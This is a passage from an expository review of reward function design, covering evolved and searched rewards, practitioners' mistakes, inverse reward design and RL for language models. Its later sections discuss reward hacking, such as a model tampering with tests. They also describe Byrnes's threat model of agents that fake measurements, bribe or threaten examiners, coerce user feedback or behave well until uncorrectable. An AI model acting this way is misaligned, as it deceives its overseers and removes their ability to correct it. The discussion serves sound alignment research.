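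Rigoli offers an explanation for abstract values but calls it speculative. Suppose social approval has taught someone to value attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents. The person's brain might identify "respecting tradition" as what these have in common, then value it for its own sake in new situations. No experiment has tested this step. The same three habits also fit "doing what my parents want", and Rigoli doesn't say which principle the person would adopt.

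A situation in which the principles conflict might reveal the answer, for example if the parents themselves gave up the tradition. Someone who carried on alone, without anyone's approval, would be more likely to have acquired respect for tradition as an end. There is also evidence that people form most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them, although migration and other upheavals can change them. Acquired ends should persist in this way, but the values would also persist if the same families and communities kept rewarding the same behaviour.

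## Can good reward functions be found by automated search?

Automated searches have found reward functions that help artificial agents learn, in one case on a task the search never used. But the designer must already have a way to measure success, and a reward that works well in the search environments can fail when something new appears.

The 2009 experiments tested every candidate on a list, which is practical only when a reward function consists of a few numbers. Other methods breed new candidates from successful ones, calculate which small change would improve a candidate, or ask a language model to write one.

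### Rewards that evolve

Evolved rewards are older than the 2009 theory. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, put a population of simulated agents into a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. Its *action network* chose its moves and changed as the agent learned. Its *evaluation network* turned what the agent sensed into a number for how good the situation was, and stayed fixed for life. The reward was the change in this number from one step to the next:

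r = E(now) − E(one step ago).

If a move raised the evaluation, the agent became more likely to repeat it. An agent whose evaluation happened to rise near carnivores would therefore learn to approach them.

Ackley and Littman let agents reproduce or die according to their health and energy instead of scoring them. Mutation varied the inherited weights of both networks. Selection could improve the evaluation network because agents with better evaluations learned behavior that kept them alive longer.

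Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, pointed out that this was a fairly easy problem for evolution, because the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs and only had to treat more of each as good. In their own simulations, nothing marked which features of the world mattered for fitness. Some populations still evolved fairly accurate evaluations, though others did not. The successful evaluations were also systematically distorted, often in ways that improved behaviour, which is consistent with the theory that a reward should correct for an agent's limitations.

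The original experiment is hard to assess because Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt it and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population. They also tested replacing the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. The table shows the average number of steps before the whole population died, with each trial limited to 2,000 steps.

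| Population | Neural networks | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | not tested |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps. With neural networks, adding evolution to learning gained about 60 steps. That gain can't all be credited to the evolved reward, because agents also inherited their action networks. Switching from neural networks to if-then rules gained about 200 steps. But 2,000 steps is a short time for evolution, and Ackley and Littman ran some of their populations for millions of steps.

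In those long runs, according to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, some behaviour that agents had at first learned became innate. Agents with good innate behaviour could then survive even with a bad learning system, because they no longer depended on it. An evolved reward may therefore deteriorate once the behaviour it used to teach is innate.

Niekum evolved reward programs for the Hungry-Thirsty world and gave every agent the same learning algorithm, so any improvement had to come from the reward. When the programs could also use the agent's position, the search did worse at first than the search without position, but did better after about ten generations.

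Niekum looked for a different problem that was easier to learn and whose solution also worked well for the original one, and did not restrict the search to shaping rewards, whose effect fades with experience.

### Improving a reward during one life

An evolutionary search has to run whole lifetimes to find out whether a new candidate reward function is better. A gradient method instead calculates how a small change in each parameter of the reward function would affect the objective, then adjusts every parameter in the direction that improves it.

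In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, did this for planning agents such as the bird that searches three corridors for worms. They observed that a planner is a procedure for turning a reward function into behaviour. The numbers that define the reward therefore also control the behaviour, and a program can adjust them while the bird is foraging. At each time step:

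1. The bird's reward is a weighted sum of features, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, such as whether it has just eaten and how long ago it last visited this square.
2. The bird plans d steps ahead. It scores each action a, given its observation o, as Q_d(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max Q_{d−1}(o′, b). Here T is the probability, in its model, of observing o′ next, and "max" picks the best next action b. With d = 0, the score is simply R(o, a).
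3. The bird chooses an action at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. The probability μ(a) is proportional to exp(τQ(a)), where a larger τ favours the best action more strongly.
4. The program calculates how each weight affected the probability of the chosen action, and adds this to a fading record: z ← βz + ∇ ln μ(a). The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one for each weight.
5. The program updates the weights using the designer's reward: w ← w + α × r_task × z.

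Suppose the bird doesn't plan ahead and has one weight for going left and one for going right. Both weights are 0, so it goes either way with probability 0.5. It goes right and finds a worm, worth 1. If τ is 1, the slopes are 0.5 for the right-hand weight and −0.5 for the left-hand one. With α at 0.1, the weights become 0.05 and −0.05, and the chance of going right next time rises to 52.5 percent.

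When the bird does plan, the calculation in step 4 follows the plan. A reward for a square three steps away affects the score of the first move by γ³ times the probability, in the bird's model, of reaching that square.

Sorg and colleagues proved that, under technical conditions, the weights converge, typically to a point that no small change would improve, though a much better reward function might exist elsewhere. As in their other foraging experiments, changing the reward helped only the birds that couldn't plan far enough ahead.

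They also proved that the right reward can overcome any mistake in the agent's model. To make the planner give every action a desired score C(o, a), the designer can set

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max C(o′, b).

The planner adds the subtracted term back when it looks ahead, so errors in the model cancel out. In one experiment, the birds' model left out the walls between the corridors. Birds with a separate reward for every combination of observation and action eventually foraged as well as possible, but took more than ten times as long as with an accurate model. Birds that ignored the model learned fastest.

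A table of rewards like this is close to a list of instructions for each square. It can correct the bird's behaviour in one maze but would be little use in a maze with a different layout. A reward based on how recently the bird had visited each square had fewer numbers to adjust. With this reward, birds that planned three to five steps ahead reached the best performance sooner than with the table, but birds that planned fewer than three steps ahead never reached it.

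### Two updates for an agent that learns

The gradient is harder to calculate when the agent learns its policy, because the reward affects behaviour only through what the agent learns. Dabney and Barto (2010) addressed this by working backwards through an agent's experience to find how its reward function had affected its fitness. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) presents a method for agents with large neural networks.

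One network, with parameters θ, is the agent's policy. Another, with parameters η, produces a learned reward r_η for each state and action. The inner update trains the policy on the sum of the two rewards:

θ′ = θ + α × G × ∇_θ ln π_θ(a | s).

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and G is the discounted sum of r_task + λr_η from that step onwards. The weight λ sets how much the learned reward counts. If G is positive, the update makes the chosen action more likely.

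The outer update changes the learned reward according to its effect on task reward alone:

η′ = η + β × ∇_θ′ J_task(θ′) × ∇_η θ′.

J_task is the expected total task reward, and β sets the size of the change. The last factor measures how a change in the learned reward would have changed the new policy. The factor before it measures how a change in the new policy would affect task reward. Their product measures how a change in the learned reward would affect task reward.

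Suppose an agent chooses action A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and action B otherwise. Both θ and the learned reward for A start at 0. Let α be 0.1 and λ and β be 1. The agent chooses A and scores one point.

- *Inner update*: the slope of ln π is 0.5, so θ rises to 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The chance of choosing A is now about 51 percent.
- *Outer update*: one more unit of learned reward would have raised θ by another 0.05. From this one attempt, the program estimates that task reward rises by about 0.5 for each unit of θ. The learned reward for A therefore rises to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

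If A had lost a point, its learned reward would have fallen to −0.025. Here the learned reward only tracks the task reward, but it can help more when points are delayed. If A opens a door and the point comes 20 steps later, the outer update can attach an immediate reward to opening the door.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games. Agents with a learned reward outperformed agents with only the game score in all 15, and by more than ten percent in nine. In all but two games, they also beat agents that received a small constant bonus for staying alive. But the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward in each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings. Some of the improvement may therefore come from luck or tuning.

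A test on five simulated robots avoided this problem by using the same settings for all of them. The robots received their task reward in batches, up to 20 steps late. The learned reward improved performance for four robots and reduced it for one. When the policy received only the learned reward, three robots did about as well as before, one did worse and one did better. The learned reward evidently contained most of the information the robots needed about the task.

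### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

The 2018 method learned a reward during one agent's training on one task. A follow-up paper, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019), returned to the setting of the 2009 theory, in which each life starts with an untrained agent in a new world and only the reward function carries over. The outer update now adjusted the reward function to increase task reward over the whole life. The reward function was a neural network with a memory, so its output could depend on the agent's whole life so far.

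The program could not trace the reward's effect through a whole life, which contained hundreds or thousands of policy updates. It traced the effect through a few updates and used another network to estimate how much task reward the agent would earn in the rest of its life.

The researchers designed four small grid worlds to find out what such a reward could learn:

- *A hidden goal.* The goal stayed in one place for a life of 200 episodes, but moved between lives. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to return there without exploring further. Standard curiosity rewards kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal.
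- *Objects of uncertain value.* In each life, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward steered the agent away from B, had it try A and C, and then favoured the better one.
- *A key and boxes.* The agent had to fetch a key, itself worth nothing, before it could open a box. With task reward alone, agents never learned to open any box. With the learned reward, they explored almost as well as possible.
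- *Values that changed.* The values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward became negative for the agent's current habit a few episodes *before* each swap, which made the agent less committed to it and quicker to adapt.

The second world shows why rewarding an agent for trying uncertain things can help. A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25, so an agent that had to choose without trying them should always take C. But an agent that tries both and then keeps the better one gets about 0.40 per episode. Curiosity developed without anyone programming it into the reward function, because information gained early in a life was useful later.

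Performance was much worse when the reward function had no memory and its network received only the current step, because the rewards then couldn't depend on which places or objects the agent had already tried. Like the rule by which a finch matches its song to its tutor's, the reward function stayed the same for life, but the rewards it produced depended on experience.

Zheng and colleagues also compared passing on a learned reward with passing on a learned policy. One type of inherited policy did better than the learned reward in the original worlds, because its agents could already navigate at the start of life. But when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, inherited policies did poorly, while new agents could still learn from the reward. The reward also helped agents that could move diagonally, and agents that used Q-learning instead of the algorithm used to train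 the reward.

A reward can help a new learner without being the best one for it, so this result is compatible with the finding by Booth and colleagues that a small change in a learner can reorder the best rewards. The reward transferred well here partly because it depended on where the agent went, not on which button it pressed.

Automated search can also improve the learner directly. Metoyer cites a 2025 *Nature* paper in which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues searched for the rule that agents use to update themselves. The rule they found outperformed existing rules on Atari games and beat several algorithms on tests not used in the search.

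### Language models that write rewards

All these searches start with little or no knowledge of what a key or a door is for, but a language model can draw on the code and descriptions in its training data. In Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented in 2023, a language model writes reward functions as code. A program trains agents with these functions and measures how well the agents perform the task, and the language model uses the results to write better versions. According to Metoyer's summary, these rewards outperformed expert-written ones on most of the tasks.

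Like Niekum's genetic programming, Eureka repeatedly alters programs and keeps what works. Its language model can often infer from a variable's name that the variable matters, whereas random mutation finds this only by chance. Eureka can also work with any learner, because it doesn't require calculating how a reward affects learning. The finished code is readable by people.

The advantage should be smaller on tasks unlike anything in the model's training data. Tests on well-known tasks may also overstate how well the method works, because the training data may include good human-written rewards for them. A language model's predictions about what matters are not enough by themselves, since Eureka still needs a measure of task success to choose between rewards.

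### Four drives and an unseen task

In late October 2026, Metoyer tested whether a reward found by search would work on a new task, and whether it would still work when a new shortcut was available. Metoyer published the search procedure and all the main tests before running the search, so that the results would not influence the choice of tests.

The tasks were small grid puzzles with keys, doors and other objects. Each candidate reward had four needs, which the agent could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing something. A need h ranged from 0 to 1 and started each episode at 0.5. The reward was the fall in a weighted drive:

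r = V(before) − V(after), where V = Σ w × h².

This is a version of the drive-reduction reward with every setpoint at 0. For each need, the search could adjust the weight w, how much each event relieved the need, and how fast the need grew back. A negative weight turned an event into something to avoid.

Metoyer tested 120 candidate reward functions with each of two search methods. One method, CMA-ES, concentrated on regions where earlier candidates had done well, while the other drew candidates at random. Metoyer used each candidate to train three agents on each of two tasks, which took 1,440 training runs. Another 120 runs retested the three best candidates from each method, bringing the total to 1,560. A candidate's score was its agents' average success rate over all of training, so its agents had to learn quickly for it to score well.

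The reward function selected from the CMA-ES search gave a reward for the first pickup, the first drop and the first opening or closing in each episode. The first pickup, for example, reduced a need of 0.5 to zero and earned 0.632 × 0.5² ≈ 0.16. Repeats earned nothing because only the need for new views grew back.

Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each reward on DoorKey and UnlockPickup, the two tasks used in the search, and on KeyCorridor, which the search had not used. Every agent also received the task reward.

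| Added reward | KeyCorridor (new) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Novelty | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Best from random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Hand-designed satiation reward | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

On the new task, the CMA-ES reward beat the random-search reward, the novelty reward and the task reward alone, as Metoyer had predicted. However, only 4 of the 20 agents trained with it learned to solve the puzzle reliably, compared with all 20 trained with the hand-designed reward.

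The hand-designed reward had an advantage on KeyCorridor, where Metoyer had set it to respond only to picking up a key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where it responded to any pickup and any door, it did much worse than the searched rewards. Metoyer suggests that the searched reward may have failed to guide many agents on KeyCorridor because it rewarded opening only the first door. An agent had to open an ordinary door to get the key, so it could use up the reward before reaching the locked door. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the hand-designed reward also differed in that its need to open the locked door grew back.

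If knowing which events matter explains the gap, language models might narrow it, because they could identify the locked door as important from a description of the puzzle.

CMA-ES had no clear advantage over random search on the two tasks used for the search. Metoyer had predicted that the CMA-ES reward would beat the random-search reward on both, but neither prediction held. One possible reason is that a good reward depended mainly on four yes-or-no choices, such as whether picking things up should be rewarding. Random candidates would get all four right one time in 16, or seven or eight times in 120 attempts. This explanation came after the results. A reward with hundreds of numbers might well need a more sophisticated search.

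### A shortcut the search never met

Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward and gave half of them a new action that immediately set all four needs to zero without affecting the puzzle. The total learned reward in an episode could be at most about 0.64, and an agent that took this action at the start collected all of it at once.

With the reset, the average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents had achieved with task reward alone. The number of agents that solved the puzzle fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Metoyer had predicted the drop from the reward's weights before training these agents.

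By the end of training, the agents used the reset on 7.9 percent of steps, less than the 14.3 percent expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. They still behaved much more randomly than agents without the reset. Once they had collected the reward by pressing the reset, they had little left to gain from picking up the key or opening the door. This may explain why the learned reward stopped helping, but not why it did worse than no added reward. In Metoyer's earlier study, a hand-designed satiation reward failed in a similar way.

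The search couldn't have selected against this weakness, because no agent in the search had a reset. Metoyer recommends including likely shortcuts in the search. But designers can include only the shortcuts they think of. Evolution has a similar limitation, since selection in a world without saccharin couldn't have made animals resist it. Metoyer also recommends using tasks that differ more from one another. DoorKey and UnlockPickup both require the agent to get a key and open a door, so a reward could do well on both without being useful more generally.

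### When is a search worth the cost?

Metoyer's search cost about $22 in computing, or 1.4 cents per training run. Even so, it wasn't an efficient way to solve DoorKey alone. With only the task reward, 8 of 20 agents solved that puzzle, so training five such agents would give about a 92 percent chance that at least one succeeded. The search was more useful for UnlockPickup and KeyCorridor, where none of the 20 agents trained with only the task reward succeeded.

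At $10,000 per training run, 1,560 runs would cost $15.6 million. To justify a search, designers would have to reuse the reward many times or lower the cost by searching with smaller agents. The second option is risky because the best reward depends on the learner. Gradient methods can reduce the cost by improving a reward during a single training run, but they save less if designers have to repeat the run to find good settings, as Zheng and colleagues did for the Atari games.

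### The search needs an objective too

Each of these methods evaluates candidate rewards by a criterion separate from the rewards themselves. For Ackley and Littman's agents, the criterion was survival and reproduction under rules the experimenters had written. Niekum's search used time without hunger, the Atari work used the game score, and Metoyer used how often agents solved the puzzles.

Searching still makes the designer's job easier, because the objective doesn't have to be something an agent can learn from. A record of success or failure gives an untrained agent almost no guidance, but it can be enough to compare two reward functions after agents have been trained with each. The designer can then define success and use the search to find rewards for the intermediate steps.

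Automated search doesn't help when the designer can't measure success. Zheng and colleagues give the examples of an agent that should satisfy the people it works with and a system that should save energy while working quickly. Someone has to decide how to measure satisfaction, or how much speed is worth a unit of energy, before a search can begin. If that measure is wrong, a better search may only find a reward that produces the wrong behaviour more effectively.

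## What do these accounts imply for designing rewards for AI?

The work on evolved and searched rewards supports three pieces of advice for designing AI rewards. The reward need not equal the designer's objective. It should suit a particular learner and the range of environments that learner will meet. The designer should judge it by a separate measure of success. The first can become dangerous as agents improve, and experienced practitioners often fail to follow the other two.

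### When a useful difference becomes harmful

A reward can differ from the designer's objective by design or by mistake. Singh and colleagues studied deliberate differences, where the designer knows the objective but gets better results by rewarding something else, because the agent is limited. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied accidental ones, where the designer tries to write down the objective and leaves something out. The agent can't distinguish the two cases because it receives only a number.

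A reward that compensates for an agent's limitations can become the wrong reward if the agent improves. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, the best reward for lives of medium length penalized the fish that the designer wanted, because the agent had too little time to benefit from learning to fish. An agent that learned ten times faster would have enough time, but the same reward would still teach it to avoid fish.

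*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) examined how agents trained on flawed rewards behave as they become more capable. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse on the true objective. In some cases, performance on the true objective fell sharply once capability passed a threshold. A designer testing gradually more capable agents might therefore see no warning before one failed.

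*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows mathematically how hard it is to rule out reward hacking. It defines a reward as hackable if some change of policy raises that reward while lowering the true reward. Suppose a robot should clean three rooms, but its reward counts only the kitchen. If it stops cleaning the other two rooms and cleans the kitchen instead, its reward rises and the house gets dirtier. Leaving out part of the objective is therefore not a safe simplification, even if the rest is correct.

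A designer who uses a reward to compensate for an agent's weakness should therefore check it again whenever the agent changes.

### Thirty practitioners and a small grid

Most practitioners seem to design rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight driving papers whose authors described their process. All eight teams had adjusted a reward by hand until the learned driving was satisfactory. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had used trial and error for their latest reward.

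To see how well this works, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour with the Hungry-Thirsty task. All of them had researched or used reinforcement learning, or passed a course that covered it in depth. The researchers call them experts, though 7 were undergraduates and only one had finished a doctorate. Each participant chose the four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted the best combination. Everyone received $40, and the ten whose agents ate the most received another $10. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four one.

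Every algorithm available to the participants could learn from a simple reward of 1 for each step when the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, but 97 percent of participants added something to it.

Of the 30 rewards participants submitted, 25 made the right behaviour optimal when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 rewards, or 53 percent, would lead even a perfect learner to do the wrong thing in some layouts.

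The main cause was a misunderstanding about what a reward is. Most participants (83 percent) rated how good it was to be in each situation, as if marking it out of ten. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. That ranking sounds reasonable, but the agent adds rewards up over time. By standing at the water and drinking, it can collect about 0.3 per step forever. If the food is nine steps away, a successful trip earns roughly

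9 × 0.3 (walking there) + 10 × 1 (eating until thirst returns) − 9 × 1 (walking back) = 3.7.

The trip takes 28 steps, so it earns only 0.13 per step. The best policy is never to eat. Only 30 percent of the participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of the 22 participants (68 percent) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts had overfitted their reward, fitting it too closely to one learner. The researchers trained three standard neural-network algorithms on every reward each person had tried. They counted a submission as overfitted if one of the person's other rewards clearly beat it with any of the three algorithms. In one case, a rejected reward led to 138,092 not-hungry steps over 5,000 episodes, and the submitted one led to 1,031.

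The 68 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. "Clearly" meant a lead of 20,000 steps, which is only four per 200-step episode, and one win out of three was enough. The test also didn't take into account the algorithms that participants had chosen, so it shows only that most people passed over a reward that would have suited some other learner better, not that the submitted rewards worked better with the chosen algorithms. The researchers' larger simulations are stronger evidence that a reward must fit its learner, because changing the settings almost completely reordered the rewards.

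### A score the agent doesn't learn from

The agent that never eats would still have a rising reward curve as it learned to stay at the water. Only a count of its meals would reveal the problem. Booth and colleagues therefore advise defining one reward to state the task and another to help the agent learn, so that researchers can adjust the second without changing how they measure success. Of the ten papers in the driving study, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, which makes such adjustments hard for others to check.

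Some designers can recognize good behaviour without being able to write a reward function for it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers them a measure of how far a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of behaviour. If someone prefers a car that waits behind a stalled truck to one that swerves around it, and the reward function ranks them the other way round, it needs changing. The measure relies on the person's preferences, which may not reflect what they really want.

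The designer also has to decide where to test the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes environments likely to expose a flaw in the reward. Using these environments helped recover a good reward faster than using random ones or those that looked hardest. For example, the reward led the car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. These tests used a simulated designer, so they don't show how much the method would help a person.

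### Treating a written reward as evidence

Testing can't cover everything, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to make the agent account for its designer's oversights. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass and writes a reward for those, but the robot then comes across lava.

Their method, *inverse reward design*, treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. A reward here is a list of weights, w, one for each feature, such as a square of grass. If w̃ is the list Alice wrote, the robot's belief that she really wants w is

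P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

- P(w) is how likely the robot thought w was beforehand.
- φ̃ counts the features the robot meets when it follows w̃ in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the truth.
- β is how reliable the robot thinks Alice is.
- Z(w) adds up the same exponential term for every reward Alice could have written, so w gains support only if her choice did well compared with the alternatives.

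Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one across four squares of dirt and one across two squares of grass. Alice's reward sends the robot over the dirt, and the only other reward she could have written would send it over the grass. Let β be 1, and suppose the robot starts with three equally likely ideas of what she wants:

| What Alice might want | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Chance of writing this reward | Updated belief |
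|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grass; lava is like dirt | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Avoid grass and lava | −1 | −3 | −100 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Take the shortest route | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.12 | 6% |

In the first row, the dirt route is worth −4 and the grass route −6, so the chance is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88. The second row gives the same answer because neither route contains lava. Alice's reward is good evidence that she dislikes grass but no evidence about lava.

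The robot then must choose between a shortcut across two squares of lava and a detour across eight squares of dirt. If it assumes lava is like dirt, it compares −2 with −8 and drives into the lava. If it plans for the worst plausible case, it compares −200 with −8 and takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on training maps with 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, then on maps with 5 percent lava. Robots that planned for the worst plausible reward entered lava less often than those that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no category for lava and received only 50 sensor readings for each square. The task was harder when a classifier first sorted every square into a familiar type, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

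The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold. The researchers suggest that it should ask the designer instead. The method also fails if none of the candidates resembles the true reward, and it is slow in a complicated world because it requires solving a planning problem many times.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many participants wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and not in others. But the results also challenge the method's model of the designer, which treats mistakes as random and worse ones as less likely, because most participants shared one systematic misunderstanding. An agent designed to account for this misunderstanding could interpret the four numbers as a ranking of situations, and Booth and colleagues suggest further work on this approach.

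An agent can also misread a reward that deliberately differs from the designer's goal. If it found a penalty for fish and assumed that the designer had written it for a perfect planner, it might conclude that the designer disliked fish. To interpret the penalty correctly, it would have to know that the reward was meant for a slow learner. The general definition of inverse reward design allows for this, but the experiments assumed a nearly optimal planner.

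### Where the comparison with language models holds

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing, which they call *pretraining*. They then use reinforcement learning to change how it behaves. The rewards come mainly from three sources:

| Source of reward | Objective | What earns reward | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Responses that help people | A response that raters would probably prefer | A persuasive wrong answer wins |
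| Automatic checks | Correct reasoning and working code | A matching answer, a valid proof or a passed test | The model tampers with the test |
| Written principles | Conduct that follows the principles | A high grade from another language model | The grader misses a violation |

For human preferences, developers commonly train a second network to give each response a score r, so that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B is

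1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, raters should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The score then serves as the reward for responses that no rater sees. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats a reward inferred this way from people's choices as a proxy, on the grounds that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly.

Automatic checks vary in how closely they match the objective. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. For AlphaProof, a valid proof is nearly the whole objective, while passing tests is only evidence that a program works.

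A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) describes how one language model can produce the reward for another by interpreting a document of written principles, such as the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models.

The counterpart of fitness is less obvious. In principle it is the developer's objective, but developers decide which rewards to keep by testing finished models and watching how people respond to them, so the outer search also relies on a proxy. Evolution has no such gap, because selection depends on how many descendants an animal actually leaves, not on an estimate of that number.

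It is even harder to say what corresponds to learned value in AI training. Some training algorithms estimate how much reward a half-finished response will earn, which is a value function in the usual sense. But Silver and Sutton observe that training on human preferences avoided the need for value functions by using human judgement instead. A doctor who approves a model's health advice is predicting that it will help, and training uses this prediction as if it were the result. In theories of hunger, the taste of food predicts its nutritional value, and digestion later corrects the prediction. The doctor's approval is closer to taste than to nutritional value, but training doesn't later correct it with evidence of whether the advice helped.

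### Where the comparison fails

The agents in the 2009 experiments began each life knowing nothing, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before it receives any reward. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this pretraining has no counterpart in animals. A language model learns to produce a word by learning to expect it, while people imitate others only when motivated to. Byrnes therefore attributes most of a language model's behaviour to human text and little to reward. The commenter on the later essay replies that pretraining supplies only potential behaviours, and that reinforcement learning selects which of them appear.

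Either way, one of the main reasons for using an indirect reward becomes weaker. The thirst penalty helped because an untrained agent almost never reached a meal. A pretrained model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has about a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so a plain reward for correct answers gives it something to learn from. This may be why such rewards have worked well in mathematics and programming, though they don't help with problems the model never solves.

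Another difference is that an animal's reward function guides its learning throughout life, while a language model's is used only in training. Silver and Sutton point out that a language model typically carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. Its reward function therefore doesn't have to guide learning in each new environment, which was the main role of a reward function in the 2009 theory. That would change if developers built agents that learned continually.

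### Rewards from experience

Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on human ratings because raters judge an action before anyone knows its consequences, so an agent can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. They propose *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens in the world, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or the strength of a new material. People can also provide grounded rewards. Someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is better evidence of the cake's quality than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

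No single measurement could make an assistant do whatever its user wanted, so one proposal is a reward function that adapts to the user. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into one number, which the assistant receives as its reward and learns from. The user's satisfaction is then used to adjust how the network combines the measurements. For example, if the user reports exhaustion, steps might count for less and sleep for more.

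This is the same search inside a search as in the 2009 experiments, with user feedback in place of fitness. Silver and Sutton make the connection in a footnote, where they describe the inner reward as an intrinsic reward that serves the feedback and cite Barto and Singh's early work.

They argue that this makes mistakes correctable. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents working alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene.

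Byrnes replies that the plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. An agent rewarded for the user's recorded steps could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's score on a Spanish exam in five years could bribe or threaten the examiner. Making user feedback part of the reward doesn't help, because the agent could force the user to give good feedback. If every combination of the measurements rewards something dangerous, no method of choosing between them, however clever, can find a safe one.

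Byrnes accepts that developers can fix such problems today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. The danger comes when an agent can foresee this and plan around it, for example by behaving well until nobody can stop it. A reward that covers only the next hour would reduce the danger, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

The disagreement depends on whether people can correct the reward faster than the agent learns to prevent it. Neither side has tested this on the kind of agent it describes. Byrnes's examples don't prove that every combination is dangerous, but Silver and Sutton haven't specified a reward function that anyone could check. Byrnes also identifies a real flaw in using feedback to measure success. Once the agent can influence the feedback, the measure is no longer independent of what the agent is trying to raise.

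Current language models are weak evidence for either side. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* wanted to talk to Byrnes again because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. But Byrnes's argument is about agents that learn nearly everything from reward, whereas Claude Code learned much of its behaviour from human text.

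### Could designers copy human social rewards?

Byrnes thinks that a safe reward function probably exists and that the human brain offers a clue. People can plan for the long term, yet many of them care about others and follow rules when nobody is watching. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex and striatum, and a part that evolution has largely specified, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part produces primary rewards, including the ones behind friendship, compassion and spite. Byrnes wants to find out how its circuits work and whether an AI's reward function could include something like them.

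Byrnes argues that researchers have neglected this question. Reinforcement learning textbooks, he says, spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and hundreds of pages on how to maximize it, and neuroscientists interested in AI study how the brain learns from rewards, not what produces them. His claim about neuroscientists is too sweeping for hunger, thirst and birdsong, where researchers have studied what produces the reward, but it is fairer for compassion.

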